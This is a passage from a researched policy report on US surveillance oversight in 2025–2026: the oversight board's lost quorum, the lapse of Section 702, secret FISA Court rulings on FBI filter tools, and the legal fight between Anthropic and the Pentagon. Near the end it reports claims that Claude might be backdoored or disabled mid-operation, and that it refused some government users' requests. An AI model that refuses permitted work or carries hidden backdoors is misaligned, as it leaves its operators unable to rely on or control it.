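On the same day, the justices decided *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025, claiming to have cause. The justices voted five to four to keep in force an order that protects her position while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had failed to let her argue her case before firing her. According to Ballotpedia, Roberts wrote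 that lifting the order would make for-cause protection "little more than at-will employment", but whether Trump may eventually remove her will depend partly on the facts. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), the ruling rests on the historical tradition of independent monetary policy, and it remains unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection.

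The exception does little to help the Board, because there was no independent office for reviewing secret surveillance in the 1790s. The Board dates from 2004, when its members served at the president's pleasure. LeBlanc and Felten also had no statute requiring cause for removal, as Cook did.

### Does writing reports count as executive power?

Another passage in *Slaughter* fits the Board better. The majority wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help it with its own functions, as long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President". It also cited a 1976 case that distinguished the power to sue people, which is executive, from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. The majority mentioned Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, which both have congressional charters, to show that Congress can create a body without giving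 it executive power.

Most of the Board's work is investigating and informing. If the FBI kept Americans' messages longer than its rules allow, a regulator with powers like the FTC's could order the FBI to delete them or take it to court. The Board can report the violation, but only the FBI, the president, Congress or a judge can act on it. On this view, a president who can't dismiss a Board member keeps all his power over the FBI.

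But unlike the Boy Scouts, the Board is part of the executive branch, where Congress placed it. Congress also had the president appoint its members and gave it a right to the agencies' records. In the *LeBlanc* case, the government also stressed that the Board advises the president on national security and coordinates the work of the agencies' privacy officers. The appeals judges noted that its members report only to the president. A court could decide that *Slaughter* forbids this arrangement, in which a body that assists Congress sits within the executive branch and has access to its records. Or it could follow Walton, who saw the right to obtain records as part of the Board's work for Congress. Either ruling remains possible because the justices expressly declined to define the limits of executive power.

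A favorable answer would still not be enough for LeBlanc and Felten, because the appeals judges ruled against them on the ground that Congress had not written a limit on removal into the Board's statute. *Slaughter* concerned whether Congress may impose such limits. The decision probably makes their task harder, because judges prefer to read an unclear statute in a way that raises no constitutional doubt. Walton refused to apply that principle because he thought the Board's design made Congress's intention clear. Judges who find the design less clear now have a stronger reason not to read a removal limit into the statute.

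The appeal was still pending in January 2026, according to the Clearinghouse's record of the case, and no ruling in it has been widely reported since *Slaughter*. The lawsuit alone can no longer restore the Board's quorum. Felten, whose term had expired, could have stayed on only until January 29, 2026. Even if the members won every remaining point, only LeBlanc would return, to a term that lasts until January 2028, and he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum.

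### Control or independence

A president has a serious argument for controlling this board. Its members read some of the government's most sensitive files, and their reports can turn Congress against a program he considers vital. If an attack follows, voters will blame him rather than the little-known board members. Roberts quoted Ulysses Grant on this problem: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?"

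Protection from removal would also protect bad members. LeBlanc himself complained in 2021 that his colleagues had failed to ask the NSA basic questions about XKEYSCORE. A president who inherited a Board like that and wanted a tougher one would have to wait for its members' terms to end. The *Slaughter* majority added that officials outside the president's control are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

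The argument for independence starts from how little the president gives up by allowing it. He can ignore every recommendation, and his own officials decide how much of a classified report the public may read. The power to dismiss members at will mainly lets him control whether anyone writes the criticism. He does not have to use that power often, because after January 2025 any member who drafts a harsh finding knows that a colleague who signs it may be dismissed.

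Secrecy also weakens the reasoning in *Slaughter*. The majority thought that presidential control helps voters because the people "know whom to blame" when officials use power badly. That may be true of the FTC, whose rules and lawsuits are public. But voters could not blame anyone for the bulk collection of phone records before 2013, because they did not know about it. Several of them learned what it had achieved only because the Board asked. An overseer that the president can't dismiss gives the public some of the knowledge that the majority's theory of accountability depends on.

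For a body that only investigates and reports, the argument for independence is the stronger of the two, but it is an argument about what Congress should have written. When Congress redesigned the Board in 2007, it could have protected the members from removal by copying a sentence from the FTC's statute. The Supreme Court might have struck that sentence down in 2026, but the members would at least have had a legal limit on removal to defend.

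### How one member kept the agency running

The agency stayed open. On October 23, 2024, three months before the removals, when LeBlanc, Felten and Franklin were all still in office, it had adopted a policy for periods with no chair and fewer than three members. The policy lets staff continue projects that a full Board had opened and publish the results as staff reports. Individual members may also issue reports under their own names.

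Under the policy, a Board without a quorum cannot give advice or publish a report in its own name, submit its half-yearly report to Congress, or ask the Attorney General for a subpoena. LeBlanc and Felten told the court that the Board could not open new oversight projects either. As the staff finish the projects that earlier members approved, they will have less and less that they are allowed to investigate.

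The government used the policy in court as evidence that the removals had done no irreparable harm. It pointed out that the Board had been short of members for much of its history and could resume full work whenever it regained a quorum. This argument has some merit, since the Board had only one member from March 2017 to September 2018 and nobody thought then that it had ceased to exist.

Judge Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia was more troubled by who controls the staff. Under the policy, the remaining members can restrict the staff's work by unanimous agreement. Williams is the only remaining member, so she can limit a staff project on her own, with no colleague to object or publish a dissent. Walton thought this deprived the Board of the bipartisan structure that Congress had given it. The Board had also depended on one member in 2017, but not because a president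 had dismissed her colleagues.

The staff still criticized the way the FBI ranks domestic terrorism threats in a 2026 report. This is some evidence against the claim that the Board has become a mouthpiece. But criticizing an agency is safest when the White House does not mind, and outsiders can't see which projects the staff might have pursued under other members.

This arrangement is temporary because Williams's term ended in January 2026. The law lets a member stay for up to one more year if no successor arrives, so she must leave by January 29, 2027, unless the Senate confirms her for another term. If no one is confirmed by then, the Board would have no members, as it did from 2008 to 2012. To restore the quorum after that, the president who eliminated it would have to nominate at least three people, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

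### The April 2026 report on Section 702

The parties in *LeBlanc* argued about whether the Board could still help Congress decide the future of Section 702, which was then due to expire in April 2026. LeBlanc and Felten thought a report was highly unlikely to be ready in time without them. The government replied that the Board had published about 300 pages on the subject in 2023 and needed only a short update. Walton doubted that an update would be enough, because Congress had expanded the program in 2024.

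The staff published a report that April, sooner than pessimists had predicted. But no members voted on it, and it could not include the kind of disagreement over US-person queries that had made the 2023 report useful.

It reports that the FBI made 57,094 of those queries in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of about 87 percent. The fall may mean that the approval and audit rules worked and that agents no longer run names through the data out of habit. But the staff feared that FBI personnel were over-deterred and were avoiding searches that would have been both lawful and useful.

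Suppose an agent learns that foreign hackers may have broken into a hospital in Ohio. A query using the hospital's email addresses might show what the hackers took and let the FBI warn the hospital. If the agent decides that the approval and the audit are not worth the trouble, the hospital gets no warning and the query count is one lower, just as it would be if she had given up a pointless search for a neighbor's name.

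The count can't distinguish between these two cases. Better evidence would be a list of times when agents wanted to search, held back, and later found that the data contained something important. The Board asked the government for this kind of evidence in 2014 and again in 2023, when officials said that their programs were valuable. A claim that the rules now prevent valuable searches should meet the same test. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to worry that the rules deter agents too much, but that worry is not a good reason to loosen them.

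Critics doubted the report's independence, and the sub-quorum policy gives them grounds. Williams had dissented in 2023, partly because she thought requiring court approval would stop agents from making useful searches. Three years later, when she alone could restrict the staff's work, they raised a similar concern about the internal rules. This does not show that she influenced them. The staff may have reached the conclusion from their own evidence, and queries had fallen so steeply that anyone might have asked whether the rules were stopping useful searches. But if other members had been in office, they could have contested the staff's conclusion in the same report, and readers could have compared the two views.

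### Data transfers from Europe

The Board's condition also matters to companies that send personal data from the European Union to the United States. EU law makes these transfers simple only if the European Commission finds that the receiving country protects the data about as well as the EU does. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, struck down two such findings for the United States, in 2015 and 2020. It objected that US surveillance laws gave US agencies too much access to Europeans' data and gave Europeans no adequate way to challenge that access.

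President Biden tried to meet these objections with an executive order in October 2022. It told the agencies to collect only what was necessary and proportionate, and led the Attorney General to set up the Data Protection Review Court, a panel that hears complaints from abroad. The order also encouraged the Board to check the agencies' new procedures and to review the handling of complaints every year. The Commission cited this oversight when it approved transfers for a third time in July 2023, so the Board became part of the evidence that someone independent was watching the agencies on Europeans' behalf. Without a quorum, the Board can't issue such a review in its own name.

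Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. The General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025 and found, among other things, that the new review court was independent enough. But EU judges assess a decision by the facts and law at the time the Commission made it. In July 2023 the Board had a quorum and nobody had dismissed its members, so the ruling did not settle whether the approval would be justified today. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

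The Commission must keep monitoring how the United States protects the data, and if the protection becomes inadequate, it can suspend or withdraw its approval without waiting for the judges. It has good reason to hesitate, since thousands of companies rely on the arrangement. The loss of the Board's quorum does not cancel the approval automatically, because the limits on collection and the review court remain in place, but it removes one of the few outside checks on whether the agencies are following those limits.

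## 2025 to 2026: an expired surveillance law and a court opinion kept secret

The FISA Court kept working after the Board lost its quorum, because no president can dismiss the court's judges. In March 2025 and again in March 2026, the court renewed Section 702 surveillance for another year while examining software that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. The government published the 2025 opinion with redactions. The 2026 opinion is still secret, although the legal deadline for releasing it passed on September 13, 2026.

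### The filter tools

The FBI called the first of these tools the Advanced Filter Function. Suppose an agent searches for a foreign hacker's emails and gets 5,000 messages, some to or from a dentist in Denver. If she types the dentist's email address into the search box, that is a US-person query, and the 2024 rules on written reasons, approval and audits apply. With the filter, she could pick the dentist from a drop-down menu and read the same messages without following those rules.

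Justice Department reviewers learned of the tool in August 2024, four months after Congress passed those rules, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026). They found that choosing a person from the menu ran a new search of the raw data rather than just sorting results the agent already had. The department told the Court that it had shut the tool off in early 2025.

Official documents confirm little about the ruling of March 17, 2026. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that the Justice Department had given Congress a classified opinion and order of that date. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) quotes unclassified government talking points, which state that the "proposed approach" for certain technical capabilities "could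 present deficiencies". The government had until April 16 to correct the problems or appeal. Even the length of the renewal is known from lawmakers, their aides and anonymous sources, including three who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026), rather than from official documents.

The New York Times reported that the judge ordered the agencies to re-engineer their filters, because narrowing a foreign target's messages to those of one American counts as a US-person query. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this. The Brennan Center for Justice, citing the Times and The Washington Post, adds that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools.

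People who have read the opinion describe it in stronger terms than the phrase "could present deficiencies" used in the talking points. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has long wanted stricter surveillance laws, told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses", though both phrases may well refer to the same pages. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, wrote after reading the opinion that it raised serious concerns about the FBI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

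Congress wrote the 2024 rules for agents who set out to read a particular American's messages, which is the purpose of the filter. The government can reasonably argue that an agent who has lawfully searched for the hacker's emails may already read all 5,000, so a filter that only sorts them just saves her time. But the more targets' messages an agent can filter at once, the closer she comes to searching the whole database for the dentist.

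In April, Wyden told the Senate, citing press reports, that the government was appealing (Congressional Record, 2026). No outcome has become public. If the government did appeal, the agencies may have kept using the filters in the meantime, as the FBI kept its old search practices during its appeal in 2018 and 2019.

Wyden has also warned about a secret interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations have relied on. Sources told Mother Jones that he was referring to a different classified opinion, not the March ruling as some reporters had assumed (*Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, 2026).

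### Searches that nobody counted

The filters also cast doubt on the official search figures. FBI queries about US persons had fallen so steeply since 2023 that the Board's staff worried in April 2026 that agents were avoiding useful searches. But picking a person from a filter menu was not counted as a query, so some of the fall may reflect agents using filters instead of the search box. The Brennan Center for Justice considers the true number for 2024 unknown and probably unknowable, and the 2025 figure incomplete as well.

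Recorded queries rose by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 to 7,413. "Sensitive" searches, which cover elected officials, candidates, journalists and activists, more than tripled, and Wyden (2026) wrote in an April letter that the FBI had refused to explain why. The increase does not prove abuse, since the FBI may search for a politician's name to warn him that foreign hackers have targeted him. The FBI's deputy director must approve these searches, but the inspector general found that the bureau did not track all the requests he received. The inspector general suggested keeping a spreadsheet that included requests the deputy director did not approve. According to Wyden, the FBI declined because this would "require additional resources". Without such a list, an auditor can't tell how often the deputy director refuses.

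The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that improper FBI searches decreased after the reforms of 2019 to 2024, reversing an increase that began around 2016. The Brennan Center objects that the reported compliance rate excludes filter searches because nobody audited them. Both may be right, if agents became more careful with the search box while nobody reviewed their use of the filters.

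### Cuts to the auditors

The Court learns about most violations from auditors in the FBI and the Justice Department. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that FBI Director Kash Patel had closed the bureau's Office of Internal Auditing, whose main job was to check the use of FISA. The first Trump administration had created the office in 2020. According to Gizmodo, its head, Cindy Hall, had been trying to expand it, but a hiring freeze stopped her, and she abruptly retired. According to The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance*, the closure was part of a wider reorganization, and the office's duties went to the division that investigates agents' shootings and misconduct.

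The Court may have lost less from the closure than it seems. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the closed office had helped the FBI follow the rules but had partly duplicated audits by the Justice Department's National Security Division. The Brennan Center credits the department's reviewers, not the FBI's, with discovering the first filter tool.

Losses in that division would matter more. CNN reported that many of the division's offices, including the one for counterterrorism, had lost at least half their employees. It is not clear whether those losses included the Section 702 auditors. If they did, the Court would probably hear about fewer violations, and a judge reviewing the next certification could mistake the drop for better compliance.

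### How the law expired

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The administration wanted an 18-month extension without changes, while members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Congress first extended the law by ten days. On April 30 it added another 45, according to The Intercept (2026).

The extra time did not produce an agreement. President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for pursuing mortgage fraud claims against Democrats, as acting director of national intelligence. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Trump also demanded that Congress pass the SAVE Act, a voting bill, before he would sign an extension, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office (*Wyden on Delay of Clayton Nomination Hearing*). In early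 June the Senate voted against opening debate on a renewal. On June 12 an automatic repeal clause in the 2008 law removed Section 702 and the rest of its title of FISA.

Collection continued because of a transition rule in the same law. As the Congressional Research Service explains, any order or directive already in force "shall continue in effect" until its own expiration date. Companies must keep handing over messages, and they remain legally protected from customers' lawsuits. The Court can still hear their challenges and enforce its orders.

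Before Section 702 lapsed, it was less certain that existing directives would remain enforceable afterward. Two companies had privately warned in 2024 that they would stop cooperating if the law expired, and Uriarte and Rhoades, officials at the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office, told Congress that year that existing directives might face challenges. But the transition rule's wording is clear, and there is a precedent. The Court compelled a company to obey a directive issued under the temporary 2007 surveillance law after that law had expired. It held that a similar transition rule preserved both the directive and the Court's power to enforce it. The Court of Review upheld the result without addressing that point.

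The whole program therefore depends until March 17, 2027 on the March 2026 order, which EPIC calls "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive". After that date, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an ordinary FISA order for each target. The Court handles only a few hundred applications a year for such orders, and Section 702 had about 350,000 targets. Even with many more judges, the Court might not be able to approve orders for a large share of those targets, because Section 702 never required the government to show that they worked for a foreign power.

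On June 6, Senators Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose and other ways to watch them, and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. If such an order covered collection from companies inside the United States, it would reopen the dispute FISA was supposed to settle in 1978 over whether a president can authorize that surveillance on his own.

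### The missed deadline

Wyden began pressing for publication before the law expired. On April 30, he agreed to let the 45-day extension go ahead in exchange for a letter from Cotton and Warner, who both supported renewing the program, asking the executive branch to release the March opinion within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from his office, includes the letter's text. The administration did not release the opinion by May 15, and there was still no public version when the Senate voted in June.

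The request was not binding, but federal law separately gives the executive branch 180 days to declassify and release such an opinion. The government had met that deadline the year before, releasing the March 18, 2025, opinion on September 12, two days early (ODNI, 2025). In 2026 the deadline passed on September 13 without a release. In October, Laperruque's *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct.

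A wish to protect methods could explain heavy redactions much better than it explains withholding the entire opinion. The government might argue that describing the filters would teach foreign targets how analysts work, but it can redact technical details. In 2025 it published an opinion that described a similar FBI tool in detail, including its drop-down menu.

EPIC asked for the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. It got no response and sued the intelligence director's office on November 24, when the opinion was 72 days overdue. The government has not publicly answered the suit. Agencies normally have 30 days to answer, so the deadline would be late December at the earliest.

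Earlier cases give EPIC some hope of getting the opinion, but less hope of getting it soon. A suit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) led to the release of more than 70 secret rulings, although a court let the government keep six entirely secret, according to EFF. In that case, a federal court in California also held that EFF could not rely on the 2015 law's publication duty in a records suit. That decision doesn't bind the court in Washington where EPIC sued, but the government will probably cite it. The Cato Institute (2026), which brought its own suit for records of Section 702 violations, complains that the FBI finished reviewing documents on March 23, 2026, and then held them for more than two weeks as the April vote approached. Records released after Congress votes are much less useful to people trying to change the law.

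With a secure position, the judge could find fault with the agencies at a time when the Board could not issue a report in its own name, but could not declassify the opinion. The opinion did reach Congress, and Massie cited it, together with a letter from Wyden on the secret interpretation, as his reason for voting against renewal. But members who had read it could not tell voters what it contained. In 2002 the Court had been able to publish its objections to the government's new rules because the legal question was unclassified. In 2026 the executive branch controlled publication of a ruling against itself, and it faced no immediate penalty for missing the deadline.

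### The fight over renewal

In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director urged Congress to restore Section 702. They warned that delay would endanger people at home and troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Supporters also say the program already has enough safeguards. The Senate Republican Leader's office lists approval by FBI lawyers, records of sensitive searches and regular reviews by the inspector general in *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*. The agencies, like the Board's two dissenters in 2023, argue that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations.

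Wyden answers that his bill has exceptions for emergencies, and that in his years on the Intelligence Committee he has never heard a convincing security argument against a warrant. He would also repeal the wider definition of a communications provider that Congress adopted in 2024. He notes that in public testimony in March, the NSA declined to claim that the change had produced any useful intelligence.

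The March ruling, if the press accounts are accurate, weakens the supporters' case. Approval by a lawyer protects the dentist only if the FBI treats the agent's action as a search for him. A warrant rule could fail in the same way if it applied only to formal searches. The Brennan Center's version would also cover the filters, because it would require a court order before an agent could access an American's messages by any method.

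The two sides also disagree about timing. Republican Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, before Democrats take control of both houses in January. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to finish in December. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports his prediction that otherwise "a very different 702" would emerge early in 2027. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that adding the renewal during final negotiations on the defense bill would avoid a proper debate and vote. By November 18 the negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

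The groups have the better argument about timing. A vote in December would probably come before the public and many of the members voting had read the latest ruling on the program. Collection can continue until March 17, so waiting would still give the new Congress about ten weeks to act. That is a tight schedule for a law that has divided Congress for years, and the government would also need time to prepare a new certification.

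## 2024 to 2026: AI programs come under national-security secrecy

Since 2024, US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic that can carry out tasks without constant supervision. These models are much more complex than the filters that troubled the FISA Court. A later president canceled the main rules for such uses, which he could do on his own because they came from the White House, not Congress.

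### The 2024 framework and its repeal

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on October 24, 2024. It directed national security agencies to adopt advanced AI, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) limited how they could use it. The framework banned some uses, including any that would violate constitutionally protected civil rights, as PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* reported. The framework also banned removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

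Agencies could still use AI for a longer list of "high-impact" purposes, such as determining a person's immigration status, if they met certain conditions. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, they had to assess the risks of each use, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and have a human oversee its decisions. They also had to list their high-impact uses in a yearly inventory and set up an AI governance board.

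Suppose an intelligence agency wanted a model to flag visa applicants as security risks. Its staff would write the risk assessment, run the tests and enter the system in the inventory. If the tests took too long, the agency's chief AI officer could waive them in writing, but the waiver would need review at least once a year, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2024). The framework required reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers, but it relied on agencies to police themselves, since everyone involved in these steps would work for the agency that wanted the model.

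President Trump replaced these rules on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework was the memorandum's companion guidance, so its bans, inventories and waiver rules almost certainly ended too. The Constitution, FISA and other statutes still apply. Agencies' own policies written under the old rules can stay in force only until agency heads revise them to match the new memorandum.

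NSPM-11 bars the agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological slant or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little, because existing law already limited what surveillance the agencies could do. The public text has no equivalent of the earlier ban on automating nuclear decisions. A new governance policy and a classified annex, both due by early September 2026, could restore such limits, but outsiders cannot check the annex. The Secretary of War also had 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

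EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 pays only lip service to civil liberties. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) sees the memorandum as part of a more cautious approach than the administration took at first. Parts of the text support each view. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it orders the NSA and others to write standard testing methods. But it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the rules, and the testing methods go to two White House officials, who review them before any publication.

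The memorandum is strictest with suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system the government depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the new policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) singles out this clause for contractors. Waivers in NSPM-11 let an agency keep working, for up to a year at a time, with a company that has broken this policy, whereas the 2024 waivers excused agencies from safeguards.

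### A secret test for commercial models

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered the classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies for special handling under that benchmark. They may then give officials access to the model up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

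The order calls this framework voluntary. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". An article in Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the president could not have imposed licensing unless a statute authorized it.

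The government had statutory authority over exports, and on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company that sells over the internet can't easily verify every customer's nationality. Lawfare reports that the models returned on July 1.

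Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the episode licensing of the worst kind, arbitrary and after the fact, and suggested that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took the restriction on OpenAI as a sign that Anthropic had not been a special case. That restriction makes Transformer's explanation less likely, though officials could have had mixed motives in June.

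The rules are also secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. A benchmark that measures how well a model breaks into computers could help attackers, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and escape special handling. But these risks don't justify hiding who decides, what score triggers a delay, how long the delay can last, or how a company can object. If those rules are secret, a developer can't tell whether officials have treated it like its competitors, and Congress can't easily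 tell whether a voluntary process has become compulsory.

A company may have trouble challenging such a decision in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts actions taken under it from the law that ordinarily lets courts review agency decisions, although a company can still raise constitutional claims. The June action did not need a judge's approval in advance, unlike a wiretap, which a FISA Court judge must approve.

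### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

By June, Anthropic was already in court with the government over its military contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited military use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

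In the fall, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. If it did not agree within three days, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services.

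Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

He relied on two laws that define the risk differently. The first, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The second, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a system, insert unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. Only the D.C. Circuit may review a designation under the second law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

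Hegseth had a reasonable point about democratic control, because voters choose the president, who commands the military, but don't choose Anthropic's executives. Commanders also have a practical problem if their software might not carry out a lawful order. But the two restrictions were among the few limits on military AI that someone outside the government had set. They were weak because the company could not enforce them through the technology or see how the military used Claude, so it would probably learn of a violation only if someone told it.

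### Two courts disagree

The California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors.

Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that once a model is running on military systems, the company can't access it, alter it, shut it off or see what users type. To change the model, it must supply a new one, which the Department tests before use. The government offered nothing to rebut this. It eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company.

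Lin rejected that argument. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The measures were also much too broad for the supposed danger, since they covered agencies with no security role and private business unrelated to the military. Officials also did not behave as if they feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, and by April the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new Mythos model.

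The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California acknowledged that judges owe deference on national security but held that they must still decide constitutional questions. Judge Lin also stressed that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026) replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supported the government, that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

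The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI purchases during a war. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government later told the court that Lin's decision did not settle its case because the two designations were distinct.

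On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas relied more on what Anthropic builds into a model before delivery than on what it might do to the model afterward. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the model had more than once refused requests from government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority considered this "ample support" for finding a security risk.

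Katsas also rejected the First Amendment claim. In his view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for favoring AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

The different definitions explain part of the conflict, since a company doesn't have to be an adversary to count as "any person". Evidence that Anthropic can't access a deployed model doesn't address the concern about refusals it trained into the model earlier. But the California record weakens that concern. One known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the overseas operation.

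The majority's reasons would easily justify buying a different model. They are less convincing as proof of a risk of sabotage or manipulation, because Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions and the Department had accepted them for two years. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar argument to the judges in May, saying that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The technology trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

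On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect for now.

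Tuli (2026) argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that judges need to separate genuine security judgments from pretexts. Judge Lin could attempt this because both sides had argued over the record. The government's claim about backdoors failed once the company that built the model could answer it. In an ex parte hearing, a judge might have read only Michael's memorandum.

### The double black box

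In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, describes the wider problem of agencies using AI models in secret. The first black box is the secrecy around national-security work, which keeps the public, and often Congress and the courts, from seeing what agencies do. Inside it is the second, the AI model, whose designers may be unable to explain why it produced a particular answer.

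Deeks argues that using opaque AI in secret national-security programs makes it harder to tell whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, and to make them give reasons for what they do. Congress, judges, inspectors general and the government's own lawyers already struggle with the secrecy. They mostly work by asking officials to explain their decisions, and officials may not know the explanation when AI is involved.

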